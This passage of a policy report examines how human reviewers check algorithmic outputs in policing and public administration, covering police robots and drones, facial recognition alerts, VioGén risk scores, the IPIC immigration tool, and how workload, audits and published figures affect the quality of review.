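All seven cases lack good figures on the reviewers themselves, though the Met's count of false alerts in 2025 comes closest.

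The most damaging mistake differs between cases. In Spain, the worst outcome follows when police accept a low score and do too little. In the other six cases, the harm mostly comes from acting on a false alert or a wrong prediction. A rule that let any reviewer with doubts stop the process would have protected four teenagers in Maryland, but it would leave more Spanish women without protection.

### Reserving the decision to a person

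The strictest rule is that only a person may decide, whatever the software recommends. This prevents a software error from leading directly to an act, but it slows decisions and takes more staff time. The rule is most attractive for lethal force, but two American disputes about police robots had little to do with software, because people operated the robots remotely.

In 2016 police in Dallas, Texas, used a robot to set off a bomb beside a gunman who had killed five officers and barricaded himself in a building. They were the first police to kill a suspect with a robot, according to Har and Lauer (2022), in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*. Officers chose the target, method and timing. They made the decision after a 45-minute gun battle and two hours of negotiation, according to Grimes (2022), in *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Halts Lethal Robot Policy*.

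On 29 November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots for potentially lethal force. The police chief called this a "last resort option" in the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots 22-172* (2022). Fortune (2022) reports that only a few high-ranking officers could authorise it, and only when lives were at stake. They first had to try other tactics or conclude that other tactics would not subdue the suspect. The second alternative was a weak safeguard because the same officers could decide that they needn't try anything else.

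A week later, after protests, the supervisors voted unanimously to ban the use of robots for deadly force, according to Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots patrol* (2022). The original policy already left the decision to a senior officer, so the supervisors were rejecting a weapon rather than an automated decision.

In CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*, Eleni Manis of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, worries that officers who kill from a distance "may not appreciate the gravity of what they're doing". Distance could also make officers more careful, because they can wait if they aren't in danger. It also weakens the usual justification for shooting, since human rights law requires a threat to a person, and damage to a robot doesn't count. But hostages or bystanders might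 still be in danger, and police want armed robots for those emergencies.

Requiring a person to decide whether to use force would matter more if software began to pick targets. If a robot's camera labelled someone as armed and the officer saw only that label and a blurred picture, the officer would know little more than the police who went to Kenwood High School looking for a person with a weapon. A useful rule would therefore specify what the officer must see and confirm before using force.

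### Police robots since 2022

The San Francisco Police Department's *Response to AB 481 Letter of Inquiry* (July 2024) says that equipment it planned to buy for $269,800 would "not be used as a deadly force option". In 2025 the department had 17 ground robots but deployed only its Throwbots, seven times, during high-risk operations and searches. Its *AB481 Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists no injuries. New York's police also have a policy against arming robots. A city council member has proposed making that ban permanent, though her bill would not cover drones.

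Practice seems to be changing fastest with drones. Bindman's *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home* describes how deputies in Sacramento County, California, flew a drone into a house in June 2026 and used a magnet to pull a knife from the hand of an apparently unconscious suspect. EFF reports that the company Campus Guardian Angel planned trials in Georgia and Florida schools in autumn 2026. Its drones are designed to crash into a gunman or shoot irritants at him.

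Guariglia (2026) writes in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that many Americans are discovering that no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. California's legislature passed restrictions in 2024, but the governor vetoed them, arguing that police need to "sometimes use remotely operated robots to deploy less-lethal force", according to Governing. By June 2026, the Massachusetts House of Representatives had voted 155 to 1 for a bill against weaponised robots. The bill would still let police use robots for bomb disposal and in emergencies, according to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*.

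EFF wants any ban to cover robots and drones, and to also forbid lesser force such as pepper spray. Such a ban would apparently still allow the magnet, which hurt nobody.

### Independent evidence before coercion

Requiring independent evidence before an arrest or search deals with reviewers who merely repeat the machine's comparison, at the cost of some delay.

Checks can also harm innocent people. To find out whether a man was at work on the day of a burglary, detectives may have to ring his employer, who might remember the call long afterwards. Officers should start with the least intrusive check that could settle the matter, such as looking at a record they already hold.

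Gathering evidence after a gun alert could be dangerous, so no school should send a teacher to inspect a possible gun. Staff could look at another camera or call someone who can already see the students. If neither is possible, the police may have to respond on weak evidence, but staff can still tell officers how weak it is.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch a colleague's mistake but may also reject a correct alert. The AI Act requires a second reviewer for some face matches. Suppose software issues 109 alerts, of which 9 are correct, and police act on an alert only if both reviewers accept it. Each reviewer accepts 90% of the correct alerts and 30% of the false ones.

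| | Correct alerts acted on | False alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | About 8 | 30 |
| Two reviewers with unrelated mistakes | About 7 | 9 |
| Two reviewers, the second copying the first | About 8 | 30 |

Adding a second reviewer prevents 21 wrongful stops but causes about one wanted person to be missed. The second reviewer needs to check only the 38 or so alerts that the first accepted, which limits the extra work. But if a supervisor sends only accepted alerts, the second reviewer can tell what the first decided, so the supervisor should include some rejected alerts too.

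When two officers review a VioGén score, either should be able to raise it without the other's agreement. If each officer notices half of the dangerously low scores, and their mistakes are unrelated, this rule would correct three quarters of those scores, compared with a quarter if both had to agree. Police would, however, have to protect more women who turn out not to need it.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

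Reviewers can record their own view before seeing the software's result, as participants in the West Point experiment did. This addresses automation bias because reviewers cannot defer to a result they have not seen.

A Spanish officer could fill in the VioGén form, choose a risk level and only then see the score. The ministry would learn how often officers disagree with the software and how often they abandon their own view, which the 95% figure doesn't show. Police have made more than eight million assessments since 2007, so an extra minute for each would have added about 7,000 hours of work a year, equivalent to four or five full-time officers across all the forces that use VioGén.

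The method works less well when the software selects the cases. An operator who receives a live facial recognition alert already knows that the software has found a match. Police could mix in pairs of faces that the software had rejected, but the operator would then have less time to check real alerts before the person walked away.

### A cancellation that binds everyone

A binding cancellation addresses the failure at Kenwood, where an alert kept circulating after a reviewer rejected it. It requires a reviewer people can reach at any hour and a way to reopen the case if new evidence appears.

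The cancellation should also stop the software from acting again on the same evidence. Meta restored accounts to the Eindhoven shop owner and the former teacher in London, but soon took action against both again. If the software acted on evidence that a reviewer had already rejected, the review gave them little protection.

Cancelling an alert too broadly creates the opposite problem, because a different alert about the same person might later be correct. If an EU passenger unit finds that a traveller only shares a name with a wanted man, it should record that they are two different people, not that the traveller is harmless.

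### Complaints and outside appeals

A complaint from the person affected is often the easiest way to get new information, provided that they know about the decision and the evidence for it. The deadline for reviewing a complaint should depend on how serious the harm is. A week may be acceptable for a deleted holiday video, but if someone is in a cell, a reviewer should check their alibi the same day.

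An outside appeal helps when an organisation is reluctant to admit its own mistakes. It adds delay and requires a second set of staff, and it fails if the organisation can withhold the evidence or ignore the ruling. Making rulings binding would not stop the organisation from withholding evidence. If Meta sent no evidence about a closed account, automatically restoring the account might let a real abuser back in. Fining Meta for failing to send the evidence would put pressure on the company without that risk.

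### Audits with the power to suspend

An audit can find bias or a faulty rule that nobody would notice in a single case. Essex Police paused its facial recognition deployments after identifying possible bias, which was the right response if the risk was serious. A pause also stops correct alerts, so police may miss people they would have found. A force has an incentive to keep a useful tool running, which is a reason to give an outside body the power to suspend it.

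According to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* (2026), a 2021 California law requires police to get approval to use listed equipment, including robots. Under the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*, the city's elected supervisors evaluate an annual report and may vote on whether to renew the policy. They approved the report for 2025. The police write the report themselves, and they received no public feedback at two community meetings about it. The supervisors would need independent figures to know when to withdraw permission.

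An audit must also be large enough to find mistakes. Police forces in England and Wales make more than 300,000 face-search requests a year, about 7,000 each on average, and must audit 1% of them. An average force would therefore check about 70. If it had mishandled 2% of its searches, it would have a one in four chance of finding no mistakes in the sample. A sample of 300 would reduce that chance to well under 1%.

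### IPIC and the effort of saying no

The design of a computer form can discourage overrides even when the rules allow them. The UK Home Office uses the Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool to recommend which cases immigration staff should consider next. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year obtaining documents about the tool.

According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, documents confirm that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group fears that staff with backlogs and targets will rubber-stamp recommendations because that takes less work.

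According to ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office told the information regulator that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff are "encouraged to reject" unsuitable ones and that there are no targets for acceptances or rejections. Accepting a recommendation does not by itself trigger any action, because staff must still enter the action in another system. The Home Office also checks a random sample of data from the tool's features or rules each year.

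The regulator accepted this account when deciding whether the Home Office could keep details of the tool secret, but it did not test how carefully staff review recommendations. The Home Office's account doesn't contradict the claim about explanations, and staff could be under pressure to get through cases quickly even without a target for acceptances. The extra data entry gives staff a second chance to notice a mistake, though they may just copy what they have already accepted.

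The two sides also disagree about what the tool affects. Privacy International says training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions and deportations. The Home Office says IPIC doesn't recommend whether to grant bail or an application, only which case a caseworker should take up. Both descriptions could be accurate if the tool suggests considering someone for deportation and an official then decides, though being near the top of the list could still have serious consequences for that person.

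Suppose an official reads 60 recommendations a day and should reject 15. If explaining each rejection takes three minutes, doing the job properly takes 45 minutes longer than accepting everything. This gives an official with a backlog a strong incentive to accept recommendations that should be rejected.

Explanations for rejections help developers find faults and managers spot prejudiced officials. But the Home Office could also ask for reasons for acceptances, at least in a random sample. If only one choice requires an explanation, it should be the one that can do more damage. For VioGén, that is keeping a low score, and for immigration enforcement, it is usually going ahead with the action.

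In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses for electronic monitoring. *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that human review is so limited that some decisions may be solely automated, in breach of Article 22. The group had announced no outcome by May 2026.

### How workload limits review

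The number of reviewers an organisation needs is the number of alerts times the minutes spent on each, divided by the minutes a reviewer can work. In a country where the EU's rules cover 50 million air passengers a year, the passenger unit would receive 295,000 matches a year, or about 800 a day, at the 2019 match rate of 0.59%. The table assumes that each employee spends six hours a day on reviews, 220 days a year.

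| Minutes per match | What there might be time for | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare names and dates of birth | 4 |
| 5 | Read the booking and check one other database | 19 |
| 15 | Look for innocent explanations and ask a colleague | 56 |
| 30 | Request a document and write detailed reasons | 112 |

A unit with ten employees would have about 2.7 minutes to review each match, compared with 6.3 minutes at the 2018 match rate of 0.25%. Adding a database or loosening the criteria can therefore more than halve the time for each review without any change to the rules on human oversight.

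When reviewers can't keep up, the organisation must decide what happens to the alerts they haven't reviewed. In 2020, YouTube removed many videos without waiting for human review. A passenger unit, by contrast, may not pass on a match until someone has reviewed it. These defaults protect different people, and an organisation should choose its default before a backlog builds up.

Urgent alerts need reviewers on duty day and night, even when there are few alerts. A lawyer for the Kenwood students says Baltimore County gets 12 false alerts a day. At two minutes each, they would take only 24 minutes a day to review, but keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes 8,760 hours a year, more than five full-time jobs. Several school districts could share a team, as long as it could cancel an alert for everyone.

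Time for follow-up matters too. Madrid has about one protection officer for every 100 women, so an officer who works 1,600 hours a year has around 18 minutes a week for each woman. That time has to cover visits, phone calls, paperwork and reconsidering her score.

### What an agency should publish

Since an override rate alone can't distinguish careful review from rubber-stamping, outsiders need several other figures, broken down by race, sex and other relevant groups where the numbers are large enough:

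- how many people the system checked, how many alerts it issued at what threshold, and how many alerts a person reviewed
- how often reviewers rejected outputs known to be wrong, and how often they rejected outputs known to be right
- the typical time per review, the share that took only a few seconds, and the number of alerts per reviewer on a busy day
- what reviewers could see besides the machine's output, and how many arrests or searches had independent evidence behind them
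- what happened afterwards, including releases, complaints, successful appeals and rulings the agency did not follow
- an estimate of the dangerous people or cases that the system or its reviewers missed
- every change to the threshold, the rules or the staffing, with its date

The best direct test of reviewers is to slip cases with known answers into their queue. Suppose two agencies both reject 20% of their alerts, and an auditor gives each one 100 false alerts and 100 correct ones. Reviewers at the first agency reject 85 of the false alerts and 5 of the correct ones. Reviewers at the second reject 20 of each, which is no better than choosing at random.

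Tests that use staged alerts have to look like ordinary work, or reviewers will concentrate only when they suspect a test. The system must also identify a staged alert as a test before anyone sends the police.

Agencies can reasonably keep some selection rules secret when publishing them would help people evade enforcement. The Home Office made this argument about IPIC, and the ICO agreed that details of how the tool selects cases would be likely to help people avoid immigration controls. Agencies could still publish how long officials spend on each recommendation and what share of known mistakes they catch, because a migrant could learn almost nothing from these figures about how to stay off the list.
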